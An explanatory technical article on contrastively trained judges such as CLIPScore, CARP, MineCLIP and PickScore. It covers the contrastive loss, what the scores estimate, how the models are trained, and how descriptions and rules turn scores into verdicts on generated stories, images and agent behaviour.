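# Using a contrastively trained model to judge generated outputs, and how far its accuracy can be trusted

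## What a contrastive judge is and what its score means

A contrastive judge is a model that grades an output, such as a story, an image or a video, by measuring how well it matches a written description. Suppose a language model has written a short story and an editor wants to know whether it is slow. The editor gives the judge the story and the sentence "This kind of drags on", and the judge returns a score, say 0.30. The same story might score 0.22 against "This ending feels abrupt". A higher score means a closer match, so the editor concludes that the story's main fault is its pace. The judge learned from a large collection of pairs, each a piece of work and a text that somebody had attached to it. It was never given a set of stories labelled "slow", so the editor is using that training for a new purpose.

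Most such judges follow the design of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Three projects first applied the method to captions, stories and videos of agents. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP unchanged to grade machine-written image captions. Earlier automatic measures compared a caption with several that people had written for the same image, whereas CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cut the CARP*, trained a judge called CARP on story passages and reviewers' comments on them. They scored nine critiques, including "This kind of drags on", against seven short stories collected from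 colleagues, to see whether CARP's choices resembled those of human readers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, trained MineCLIP on narrated YouTube videos of the game Minecraft. MineCLIP measures whether a program playing the game is doing what it was told by scoring a 16-frame clip against a goal in words, such as digging a hole.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The embeddings have 512 numbers in the CLIP version behind CLIPScore and 2,048 in CARP. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A contrastive judge has two encoders, one for outputs and one for descriptions, and both produce arrows in the same space. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. CARP's encoders both read text, one taking passages and the other critiques.

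The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, that is, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative one, and theirs mostly fell between zero and about 0.4. A score of 0.30 is therefore high for that model and does not mean "30% right".

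The cosine is also the only step that combines the output and the description. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so a description needs embedding only once however many outputs it will grade, which saves computation. But everything relevant about a story has to fit into one list of numbers before anyone has chosen the critique.

### The contrastive loss on a batch of three pairs

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a contrastive model, the loss comes from a batch of matched pairs. For example, a batch might contain three story passages, each paired with the critique a reviewer wrote about it. The encoders embed all six texts, and the table below shows the cosine of every passage with every critique. The cosines are invented, and the percentage after each one is explained under the table.

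| | "This kind of drags on" | "This ending feels abrupt" | "Could use more visual imagery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.30 (64%) | 0.22 (13%) | 0.25 (23%) |
| Passage 2 | 0.20 (14%) | 0.28 (69%) | 0.21 (17%) |
| Passage 3 | 0.26 (33%) | 0.18 (7%) | 0.29 (60%) |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The percentages are calculated by dividing each cosine by the temperature τ, a positive number, and applying the softmax to each row. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry, then divides each result by the row's total. With τ = 0.05, the first row becomes 6.0, 4.4 and 5.0. The exponentials are about 403, 81 and 148, so the first percentage is 403 divided by their sum, or 64%. Each row shows the probabilities the model assigns to the three critiques being the one that belongs to that passage.

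A lower temperature gives the top-scoring candidate a higher probability. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) report a multiplier of almost 100 for a trained CLIP. With a multiplier of 100, the same three cosines would give 99% instead of the 64% in the first row. Even a gap of 0.05 between two cosines would mean odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of the higher one.

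The loss for a row is the negative natural logarithm of the percentage on the diagonal. The three rows give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.51, an average of 0.44. Blind guessing among three critiques would give 1.10, and perfect confidence in the right answers would give 0. CLIP's loss then repeats the calculation down the columns, where the task is to pick the right passage for each critique. The columns here also average 0.44, and the final loss is the mean of the two averages. For a batch of N pairs, with s(i, k) for the cosine of output i and text k, the whole expression is:

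loss = ½ [ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln ( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ) − (1/N) Σᵢ ln ( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(k,i)/τ) ) ]

Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the scores on the diagonal and lower the rest of the table. The size of each push depends on the error. In the first row, the step pushes the true pair up with a force of 0.36, the gap between its 64% and 100%. It pushes the other two down with forces of 0.13 and 0.23, so the wrong text with the higher probability is pushed harder. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each row had 32,767 wrong texts.

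Nothing in this procedure checks that the "wrong" texts are wrong. Passage 1 may well need more visual imagery too, but the loss penalises that match anyway because the comment came from the review of another passage. Over a large dataset, a stock phrase that reviewers write about everything appears off the diagonal far more often than a rare comment does, so training keeps pushing the stock phrase's scores down.

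### What the ideal score estimates

That pattern has an exact form. Write x for an output and t for a text. Let p(t) be how common t is among all texts in the training data, and p(t|x) how common it is among the texts that go with x. A row of the table then contains one text drawn from p(t|x) and N − 1 texts drawn from p(t), in unknown order. If text i is the genuine one, the probability of seeing this row is p(tᵢ|x) multiplied by the p(t) of all the others. Comparing the N possibilities by Bayes' rule, and dividing above and below by the product of every p(t), gives

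P(text i is genuine) = [p(tᵢ|x) / p(tᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(tⱼ|x) / p(tⱼ)]

This is the argument of van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The softmax has the same shape, with exp(s(x, t)/τ) in place of each ratio. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's percentages equal the true probabilities, and so the ideal score satisfies

s(x, t)/τ = log [p(t|x) / p(t)] + a(x)

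The extra term a(x) can be any function of the output alone, because adding the same amount to every entry in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The optimal score also doesn't depend on the batch size. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the optimum in this form.

The extra term a(x) is a problem when a judge has to compare outputs. A model trained only to pick the text for a given output can rank nine critiques of one story, but it can't be relied on to rank two stories by one critique, because a(x) may differ between the stories.

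In theory, training in both directions removes the problem. The same steps applied to the columns show that the score equals log [p(x|t) / p(x)] plus a term b(t) that depends only on the text. The ratios p(t|x)/p(t) and p(x|t)/p(x) are equal, because both equal p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t)). So a(x) must equal b(t) for every output and every text, which is possible only if both are a single constant. The score is therefore that constant plus the pointwise mutual information of x and t, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's two-way loss.

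SigLIP, a later model of the CLIP type, uses a different contrastive loss that classifies each pair separately as matched or unmatched. Uchiyama and colleagues show that SigLIP's scores estimate the same log ratio. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the optimum for both kinds of loss and adds that the temperature changes only the optimum's scale.

Because of the leftover constant, a raw cosine has no natural zero. A score of 0.30 alone doesn't show whether "This kind of drags on" fits the story better or worse than it fits stories in general. Uchiyama and colleagues supply the zero by dividing exp(s/τ) by its average over a sample of ordinary texts. In the toy table, the three critiques can stand in for that sample. The first row then gives 3 × 64%, or 1.9, so the model estimates that reviewers make this complaint about passage 1 roughly twice as often as in general.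 Three texts are far too few in practice, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands.

### Specificity and quality

An ideal score measures how much more common a text is with a given output than it is overall. Suppose "I like this" makes up 25% of all comments in the training data and 30% of comments on stories like the one being judged, while "This kind of drags on" makes up 2% of all comments and 20% of comments on such stories. A reader of this story is more likely to write "I like this", but the complaint gets a much higher contrastive score (ln(20/2) ≈ 2.3) than the praise (ln(30/25) ≈ 0.18). The judge has correctly identified the comment that is more distinctive of such stories, but its score doesn't show that most readers find this story slow or that the story is bad.

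The difference between match and quality is easier to see with images. A clumsy picture that unmistakably shows a fox on a bicycle matches "a fox on a bicycle" better than a beautiful picture in which the animal might be a dog. Quality affects the score only through the description. If the description contains a judgement, such as "This is boring", the score estimates how strongly people associated that judgement with similar work. The association need not depend on the meaning of the words. Reviewers in CARP's training data tended to add a smiley to passages they liked, and Matiana and colleagues found that an emoticon alone could serve as the description for a test of approval.

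There is some direct evidence that trained models behave this way. Uchiyama and colleagues used a CLIP model to compute how far each caption in a standard collection shifts the distribution of images that could go with it. In the ideal case, this quantity is the average log ratio between a caption and its own images. The lowest-scoring captions, between 1.7 and 2.5, were remarks like "There is no image here to provide a caption for". The highest-scoring, at 8.5, included captions that quote a street sign. A caption that transcribes "Bodacious Drive" is more specific than "a street sign on a pole", but whether it is better depends on who needs the caption and why.

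The theoretical guarantees also concern matching. In *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a matching item scores higher than a non-matching one. They prove that as a model's contrastive loss approaches its minimum, this probability approaches the best achievable value, and that the shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss. This is a strong reason to trust a well-trained judge to sort matching texts from random ones. The theorem does not cover the choice between two competent captions of the same photograph, because both match.

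### Why a real model only approximates the ideal

No actual judge computes pointwise mutual information exactly, partly because its score is a dot product of two embeddings. If each output and each text is embedded as D numbers, a table of their dot products has a rank of at most D, meaning that D independent patterns account for all of it. The true table of log ratios may need far more. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* that the best D-dimensional approximation keeps the D strongest patterns and loses the rest, so the error depends on how much structure the weaker patterns hold. If a few broad regularities, such as topic and setting, account for most of the association between texts and outputs, 512 numbers may be ample. Distinctions that matter in only a few cases are more likely to be lost.

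Uesaka and colleagues point to a related difficulty with general and specific descriptions. "A photo of dogs" fits many images, "a photo of poodles" fits a subset of them, and a picture of a poodle should match both. A single vector per text has no obvious way to express that one description includes the other. Training can also stop short of the best solution that the encoders allow. Uesaka and colleagues show that if every scaled score is within Δ of the ideal, the loss of a classifier built from the scores is within 2Δ of the loss with ideal scores. This bound is hard to use because the true log ratios for photographs or stories are unknown, so nobody can measure Δ for a working model.

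Even with perfect encoders, the score would also be limited because the probabilities p(t) and p(t|x) describe the training data. For CLIP, they reflect what people write next to pictures on the web, and for CARP, what a particular community of reviewers writes about unpublished fiction. Uchiyama and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the ratios in a new application equal those in the training set. The assumption is harder to justify for machine-generated work, which may differ from anything in the judge's training data.

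### The same model as classifier and as reward model

A contrastive model can classify an input by comparing its scores with several descriptions. Radford and colleagues wrote one text per class, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and embedded each one. They computed the cosine similarity between each text and the image, applied the temperature and softmax exactly as in training, and chose the class with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because the model receives no labelled examples of the classes, only their names or descriptions. CARP classifies stories the same way, using nine critiques as the classes, including "This is boring" and "This is really exciting".

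Mathematically, the result is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, so you can change the classes by writing new sentences, without retraining. The derivation above shows that, if the scores are ideal, the softmax percentages for a set of classes equal the probability of each class, assuming all the classes are equally common. If nine stories in ten are dull, the percentages don't account for that. They also add up to 100 whatever the list contains, so one of the nine critiques will get the highest percentage even when none of them fits the story.

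Two other kinds of judge do similar work. A supervised classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled with the classes in question. A generative judge is a language or vision-language model prompted for a verdict, which it gives in words or through the probability it assigns to an answer. Generative judges can resemble contrastive ones. *PromptNCE* (2026) describes how to ask a language model which of several labels belongs to an input, and shows that the ideal answer probabilities contain the same pointwise mutual information, up to a constant shared by all the candidates.

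The score can also be used to train a generator or an agent. A model used this way is called a reward model. It scores what the system produces, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that later attempts score higher. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to kneel without writing a formula for kneeling. At each moment they rendered the robot as an image, and the reward was the cosine between CLIP's embedding of that image and its embedding of "a humanoid robot kneeling". According to *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), RoboCLIP instead gives one reward for an entire attempt, by comparing the video of it with the description of the task. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP's score both to train their Minecraft agents and, with a threshold, to decide whether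 the agents had succeeded at tasks for which the game offers no test.

A generator trained in this way should drift towards whatever the score measures, and this happened with captions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained systems to write captions that CLIP scored highly. The systems began to mention details such as the blue sign on a restaurant, which none of the human captions for that image included. A retrieval model was better at finding the right image from these captions than from human ones. But the captions scored lower on older measures of similarity to human wording than those of a system trained on such a measure.

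## Choosing or training the contrastive model

CLIP was trained on pictures from the web and the text that accompanies them, so its scores may be of little use for grading a story or a game video. Anyone setting up a contrastive judge has three options. The cheapest is to download a finished model and use it unchanged, as CLIPScore does with CLIP. This works best when the outputs and descriptions resemble the model's training data. If no finished model covers the kind of work being judged, another option is to train one on pairs from that domain. CARP and MineCLIP were trained this way, and the main difficulty is finding several hundred thousand pairs. The last option is a preference-tuned model, which usually starts from CLIP and is trained on people's choices between two outputs. The training can take little computing, but the choices are expensive to collect, and the resulting model is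 useful mainly for predicting which output people will like better.

### Off-the-shelf models

CLIP dates from 2021, and anyone can now download newer models of the same type. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of image and video models from Meta. Google's *TIPSv2* (2026) focuses on matching words to the right part of an image. *Clipstral* (2026) compares Mistral's new model of the same name with 13 other open models of up to 4 billion parameters and one larger model. The table gives average results for some of them. Retrieval is the percentage of searches in which the right item came first, and classification is the percentage of correct labels.

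| Model | Parameters (billions) | Image retrieval | Image classification | Video retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | 1.2 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Perception Encoder, size G | 2.4 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 60.9 |
| SigLIP 2, size g | 1.9 | 73.4 | 78.4 | 47.4 |
| TIPSv2, size g | 1.5 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2.1 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 8.1 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 66.2 |

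Unlike the rest, the two Qwen models use a single network to embed both texts and images, but their scores are still cosine similarities.

An average score can mislead someone choosing a model for a particular use. On everyday photographs with English captions, TIPSv2 was the best model with up to 4 billion parameters at finding the picture that matches a caption. On news photographs, it found the right picture 53% of the time, compared with 86% for Clipstral. With captions in 36 languages, TIPSv2 scored 5% and Clipstral 57%.

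The model's maximum text length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), also matters. Perception Encoder accepts at most 32 tokens in size L and 72 in size G. Most other two-encoder models stop at 64 to 77, while Clipstral has no fixed limit. Text past the limit never reaches the encoder, so a judge with a 32-token limit would grade an output against only the first sentence or two of a long description.

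In all these tests, a model picks the right item from a set of mostly unrelated ones, so a high rank is only weak evidence that it can choose between similar items. Every model in Mistral's comparison scored within 10 points of chance on a test that depends on a small detail in a large photograph, so switching to another model won't help with such details.

Most users lack the resources to train a general-purpose model of this kind. Mistral started from encoders it already had, but the image stage of its training still drew on a pool of 7.6 billion image-text pairs and took six days on 512 H100 processors. CARP and MineCLIP, which each cover a single domain, used far less data, about 1.3 million pairs for CARP and 640,000 for MineCLIP.

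### Building CARP from reviews of stories

Matiana and colleagues found no public dataset of comments on particular passages of a story, so they obtained a dataset from hosts who asked to remain anonymous. It holds 1,378,696 critiques of passages from more than 80,000 unpublished stories. They removed the pairs, about 5.5% of the total, in which the passage or the critique had fewer than eight characters (such as "lol" or "good"). An automatic classifier labelled only 32% of the critiques as positive, and the negative ones were on average twice as long. CARP therefore had much more detailed criticism than detailed praise to learn from.

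Both of CARP's encoders start from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Matiana and colleagues trained three sizes of CARP, with 58, 252 and 715 million parameters in the two encoders combined. Each encoder accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, and the software cuts off the end of any longer passage. This is a problem for critiques such as "This ending feels abrupt", because CARP doesn't receive the ending of a long story. For their comparison with human readers, the researchers collected stories short enough to fit.

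Each batch held 2,048 pairs, so every passage had 2,047 wrong critiques. A batch this large takes a lot of memory because the usual calculation stores the intermediate results for every pair at once. The researchers instead embedded the whole batch without storing those results, then went through it again in small chunks, calculating the loss for each chunk and adding up the gradients.

### Two ways to match without judging

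A model trained to match critiques with passages can find the right pair by looking for shared text. If a reviewer writes, "I'd cut 'the rain hammered on the tin roof'," only one passage in the batch is likely to contain those words. Character names cause the same problem, because if a reviewer asks why Marguerite goes back to the house, the model needs only to find the passage with Marguerite in it. Matching this way lowers the loss and raises the matching accuracy, but teaches the model nothing about writing. It doesn't help when an editor later scores a new story against "This kind of drags on", which contains no quotation or name.

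To close the first leak, the researchers compared each critique with its passage, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and found the longest sequence of words the two shared. If the sequence had four or more words, they replaced it in the critique with a placeholder. A lower threshold would have removed ordinary phrases that two texts share by chance. Searching for quotation marks worked badly, because reviewers sometimes quote without them and sometimes put their own suggested wording inside them. The researchers also replaced names with generic ones such as "Sam1", using software that recognises proper nouns and tracks which mentions refer to the same character. They checked 200 replacements by hand and found no missed names.

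Other shortcuts remain because the text still contains shared phrases of up to three words and words that reveal the subject. A critique that mentions a dragon, for example, probably belongs to a passage with a dragon in it. Training data may also have leaked into the test data. The dataset has about 17 critiques per story, and Matiana and colleagues held out 1,000 pairs without reporting that they kept whole stories apart. If they didn't, CARP had probably trained on other passages from most of the stories in its test.

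### What CARP's matching accuracy measures

On the 1,000 held-out pairs, the three sizes of CARP matched 14.2%, 14.8% and 17.6% correctly, and the largest did best. The researchers measured this after 1,400 training steps, about two passes through the data. They don't report how many candidates the model chose from. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time with all 1,000 as candidates, and 1% of the time with 100. CARP is far above chance in both cases, so its embeddings capture something that passages and their critiques have in common.

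The figure is better than it sounds, because nobody could reach 100% on this test. Many critiques would suit hundreds of passages. Matiana and colleagues also trained a language model on the same dataset to write critiques, and it produced "I think you can cut this" for passages about a drive to the beach, a winter hike and a walk in the park. A person given that critique and several passages couldn't tell which one it was written for. Even a perfect judge of pace would often fail, because many passages are slow and only one counts as correct.

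Conversely, a model could get a fair share of matches right from subject matter alone and be unable to tell a dull story from a gripping one. Matching accuracy is useful for detecting failed training or choosing between models trained on the same pairs, but it can't replace a comparison with human ratings. A harder test would make the model choose between critiques of passages from the same story, which share a subject and characters. CARP's dataset doesn't allow this because the researchers left out the story identifiers to protect the writers.

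### Adapting CLIP to Minecraft

Fan and colleagues started with more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, totaling 33 years. They listed the game's creatures, blocks and items, searched the transcripts for these words, and kept 640,000 segments of speech. They extended each segment to between 16 and 77 tokens and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment within it. The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from the clip. No one checked that the narrator was describing what was on screen, and players often talk about what they did earlier or plan to do next, so some clips probably don't match their text.

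CLIP's image encoder embeds each frame separately, so the 16 frame embeddings must be combined into one. Fan and colleagues tried two methods. One averages the embeddings, which is fast but ignores the order of the frames, so a clip of someone digging a hole gets the same score when it runs backwards. The other passes them through a small transformer, a network that can take their order into account. Apart from these new parts, the researchers adjusted only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder. Training took two passes over the data on one machine with eight V100 processors.

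The paper recommends the transformer version as the better reward in general, but results varied by task. Agents trained with the transformer version successfully hunted a cow in 84% of attempts, while those trained with the averaging version never did. Against a zombie, the averaging version succeeded in 72% of attempts and the transformer version in 47%. The averaging version is simple, so it is worth trying both.

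Adapting CLIP to Minecraft made a clear difference. With unchanged CLIP as the reward, agents had no success on the eight tasks for which the game has its own test of success. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones for CLIP's scores to be useful. Unchanged CLIP also graded some tasks poorly. Its F1 for laying a carpet was 54, compared with at least 97 for both versions of MineCLIP. This kind of training is well suited to domains where familiar words refer to unfamiliar-looking things, especially if people have already recorded and described a lot of the domain.

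### How non-matching examples shape the judge

A contrastive model learns the differences that help it separate the true text from the other texts in the batch. For a passage about a dragon, most of the 2,047 wrong critiques in CARP's batch concern something else entirely, so the model can rule them out by subject alone. Once their probabilities fall close to zero, they have almost no effect on training. To learn the difference between a slow passage and an abrupt one, the model needs wrong critiques that fit the subject but name the wrong fault. Large random batches contain a few of these by chance. A developer can also select them deliberately, at the risk of choosing critiques that are true of the passage.

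The opposite problem arises when several items in a batch have the same text. *PRTS* (2026) describes this for robot recordings, where one instruction applies to every moment. The ordinary loss would treat the instruction as correct for one moment and wrong for all the others. PRTS instead counts every moment from the recording as a match and weights each one by its position in time. The same problem arises with CARP's reviews when a batch repeats a stock phrase such as "Show, don't tell".

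A developer can also add more correct matches. Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, did this for PAC-S, a judge of captions. They considered web captions a poor standard for good captioning. Clean collections such as COCO, which has about 120,000 images with five human captions each, had proved too small to train a good judge from nothing. They therefore took CLIP and adjusted only the final step of each encoder on COCO. For every image v and human caption t, they had a captioning model write a second caption t′ and an image generator draw a second image v′. The loss is

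L = L(v, t) + 0.05 L(v′, t) + 0.1 L(v, t′)

where each term on the right is CLIP's two-way loss on a batch of 256 pairs. The human caption and the machine caption usually differ in wording and agree about the main content. Both have to beat the captions of the other 255 images, so training should favour the content they share over the phrasing.

PAC-S agreed with expert ratings somewhat better than CLIPScore did. On one standard collection, its rank correlation with the experts was 53.9, compared with 51.1 for CLIPScore, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the generated examples from the effect of training on COCO. The generated captions also contain mistakes that are trained on as if they were correct, although the captions' small weights in the loss limit the damage. The wrong captions still belong to other images, so the model never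 has to reject a caption that describes the right image with one error.

### Learning from people's choices

Preference data supplies closer comparisons, because both outputs are attempts at the same prompt. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. They then created PickScore by tuning a large version of CLIP (ViT-H/14) on 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users.

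The training loss is close to one column of the toy table in the previous section, with only two entries. With prompt t and images x₁ and x₂, the model's predicted probability that the user picks x₁ is

p̂₁ = exp(s(x₁,t)/τ) / [exp(s(x₁,t)/τ) + exp(s(x₂,t)/τ)]

and the loss is the sum of pᵢ (ln pᵢ − ln p̂ᵢ) over the two images. Here p is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. For example, take cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 and a multiplier of 100. The model gives the first image an 88% chance. The loss is 0.13 if the user did pick it, 2.13 if the user picked the other one, and 0.43 for a tie. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to prompts that appeared many times. They also tried adding the other images in the batch as wrong answers, as in ordinary contrastive training, and this made PickScore less accurate.

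Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used the same type of loss and the same version of CLIP, but a different source of choices. They hired 50 contractors to rank images and 7 to check the rankings, at 20 to 25 yuan an hour. The images came from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. They also had ChatGPT remove style words from prompts taken from a public database, because these words would unfairly disadvantage a generator that had never trained on such tags. About 15% of the original prompts named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski.

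*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes the image and the prompt together. A small added network produces the score.

| | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices for training | 583,747 | 645,090 | 1.17 million |
| Who chose | Users of a web app | Contractors | Annotators and Midjourney users |
| Starting model | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Qwen2-VL-7B |
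| Loss | Compares the choice with the softmax of two scores | Same as PickScore | Similar, but each score has an uncertainty |
| Training run | Under an hour on 8 A100s | 4,000 steps of 128 pairs | Two passes on 48 A800s |

HPSv3 gives each image a mean score and a spread, and predicts which of two images people will choose by averaging over the possible scores of both. A large spread moves the prediction towards 50%, so the model can lower its loss on pairs where people's choices look arbitrary. Ma and colleagues also had 9 to 19 people judge each newly annotated pair and trained only on those with more than 95% agreement. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out most of the close comparisons that a judge will have to make in practice.

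HPSv3 is no longer strictly a contrastive judge. It has no separate embedding for the description, so every new pair of image and prompt requires a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But it predicts people's choices better. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP and Qwen2-VL-7B, HPSv3's starting model, on the same data, Qwen2-VL-7B got 76.9% of choices right on their test set and CLIP got 63.5%. Part of the gain is probably due to size, because a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL did worse than CLIP on three older test sets.

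Tuning a model on people's choices between images changes what its scores mean. The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so training doesn't keep scores comparable between prompts. A higher PickScore for a castle than for a cat doesn't show that the castle is the better picture. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. An untuned model may therefore be safer for checking details such as whether a fox is on a bicycle. A tuned model's scores also reflect the raters' tastes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' biases may have affected the data.

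### Contrastive losses inside language reward models

Some reward models for text also use a contrastive loss, but for a different purpose. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs of responses in which one was marked as preferred, either by people or by a check of the answer. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024), a study from Scale AI, added a contrastive loss to this training. The added loss raises the cosine similarity between the model's internal states at two points in the preferred response, and lowers it between a point in the preferred response and a point in the rejected one.

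With the addition, the model became up to 9 percentage points more likely to score a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. But the model has no second encoder for descriptions, so the user can't type in a new criterion and get a score for it. The user can instead compare an output with a goal, which is normally the model's average internal state over all the preferred responses in the training data. To steer a model towards helpfulness, Nath and colleagues built the goal from responses that annotators had rated as helpful. A new criterion would therefore need new labelled examples, whereas CARP needs only a new sentence.

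## Writing the descriptions and turning scores into verdicts

In the full procedure for judging an output with a contrastive model, the user writes a description of what is wanted, adds alternative descriptions for comparison, and paraphrases each of them. The model then scores the output against every text, and a rule turns the scores into a verdict. Many judges skip a step or two. CLIPScore, for example, uses neither alternatives nor paraphrases. Even with the same model, changing the wording, the list of alternatives or the rule can turn a pass into a fail.

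### Wording that resembles the training data

A description tends to work best when it resembles the texts the model learned from, which in CLIP's case mostly describe what a picture shows. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* compares four ways of describing the goal of opening an app on a simulated Android phone. For Gmail, they would be "Open Gmail", "Open the Gmail app", "Screenshot of Gmail" and "Screenshot of Gmail on Android". The researchers used each wording to reward an agent during training, then checked how well the agent actually did. Describing the screen after success worked better than naming the action, which they think is because of how people caption images. A screenshot also shows only the result of opening an app.

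Naming the action makes more sense for MineCLIP, which scores video and learned from players' narration. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLIP4MC, a successor to MineCLIP that was trained on cleaner data. The paper's descriptions for both models give the action, terrain and tool, as in "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword".

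The reviewers in CARP's training data have habits that a user can exploit, such as marking approval with a smiley. Matiana and colleagues also noticed that reviewers often start with three dots or a quotation when they object to wording or grammar. The placeholder that replaced long quotations in the training data can therefore be used alone as the description for "this passage has a language problem". "Show, don't tell" can pick out passages with too little action, although the researchers advise using it sparingly because the complaint often depends on the rest of the story. They give no accuracy figures for these descriptions, and the placeholder could also match a good passage, since a reviewer may quote a sentence to praise it.

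Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before every caption, which slightly improved CLIPScore's agreement with human raters. "A photo of" also worked well. But rewording did not help when they wanted the score to reflect how engaging a caption is. CLIP generally scores a literal caption higher than a witty or emotional one that people find more engaging, and it still did so when the researchers inserted the caption into a sentence about what the viewer feels and thinks.

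### Alternatives and paraphrases

A raw cosine has no natural zero, so alternative descriptions give the user something to compare it with. They also determine what the judge tests. Suppose the goal is a picture of a fox riding a bicycle. If the alternatives are "a bowl of soup" and "a city at night", almost any picture of a fox will pass, including one of a fox standing next to a bicycle. Better alternatives describe mistakes the image generator is likely to make, such as "a dog riding a bicycle" and "a fox standing beside a bicycle".

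*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* used other goals an agent could achieve in the same environment, such as opening a different app, as the alternatives. This is a sensible way to tell Gmail from Google Docs, but it is less suited to telling a finished task from a nearly finished one, because no description on the list covers a nearly finished task. The researchers drew the alternatives at random once and kept them throughout training. If they had drawn new ones at every step, the same screen could have earned a reward at one moment and none at the next.

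Paraphrases make the result less dependent on an accident of wording. For each of its nine critiques, CARP's developers had a language model called Pegasus write four paraphrases, and they averaged the cosines. For m paraphrases t₁ to tₘ of a description, the score of output x is

s(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(x, tⱼ)

This adds almost no computation, because averaging the cosines gives the same result as averaging the paraphrases' unit-length embeddings and then taking one dot product with the output's embedding. The user can therefore average the embeddings once, before grading anything.

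Wording can have a large effect because the softmax magnifies small gaps. If four paraphrases of "This kind of drags on" scored 0.31, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.29 against the same story, a multiplier of 100 would turn the gap between the highest and lowest into odds of 55 to 1, even though the complaint is the same. The average, 0.29, is safer, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the paraphrases share. Its benefit for CARP is also unknown, because Matiana and colleagues don't compare their averages with single wordings. The descriptions can also be learned from data instead of written, as in CARP CoOp, a later version of the model.

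### Raw scores and top labels

The simplest rule reports the score itself, perhaps on a more convenient scale. CLIPScore is

CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the embedding of the caption and v is the embedding of the image. The usual roles are reversed here, because the text is the output and the image is what it has to match. Cosines of 0.22 and 0.30 become 0.55 and 0.75. Hessel and colleagues chose 2.5 to stretch the usual range of their cosines, which ends at about 0.4, to run from zero to one. A cosine above 0.4 gives a CLIPScore above 1, so the score is not a percentage of anything.

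Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the order of the captions. Setting negative cosines to zero matters only for RefCLIPScore, a variant that also uses human-written captions. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of CLIP-S and the candidate's highest cosine with any human caption, and a harmonic mean needs non-negative numbers. The factor of 2.5 gives the two terms roughly equal influence.

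CLIPScore can rank several captions of one image, and its average over many images can rank captioning systems, but it has no pass mark. Its scaling constant is specific to one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Hessel and colleagues warn that other versions may produce a different range of cosines, so a score of 0.75 may not mean the same thing from one version to another.

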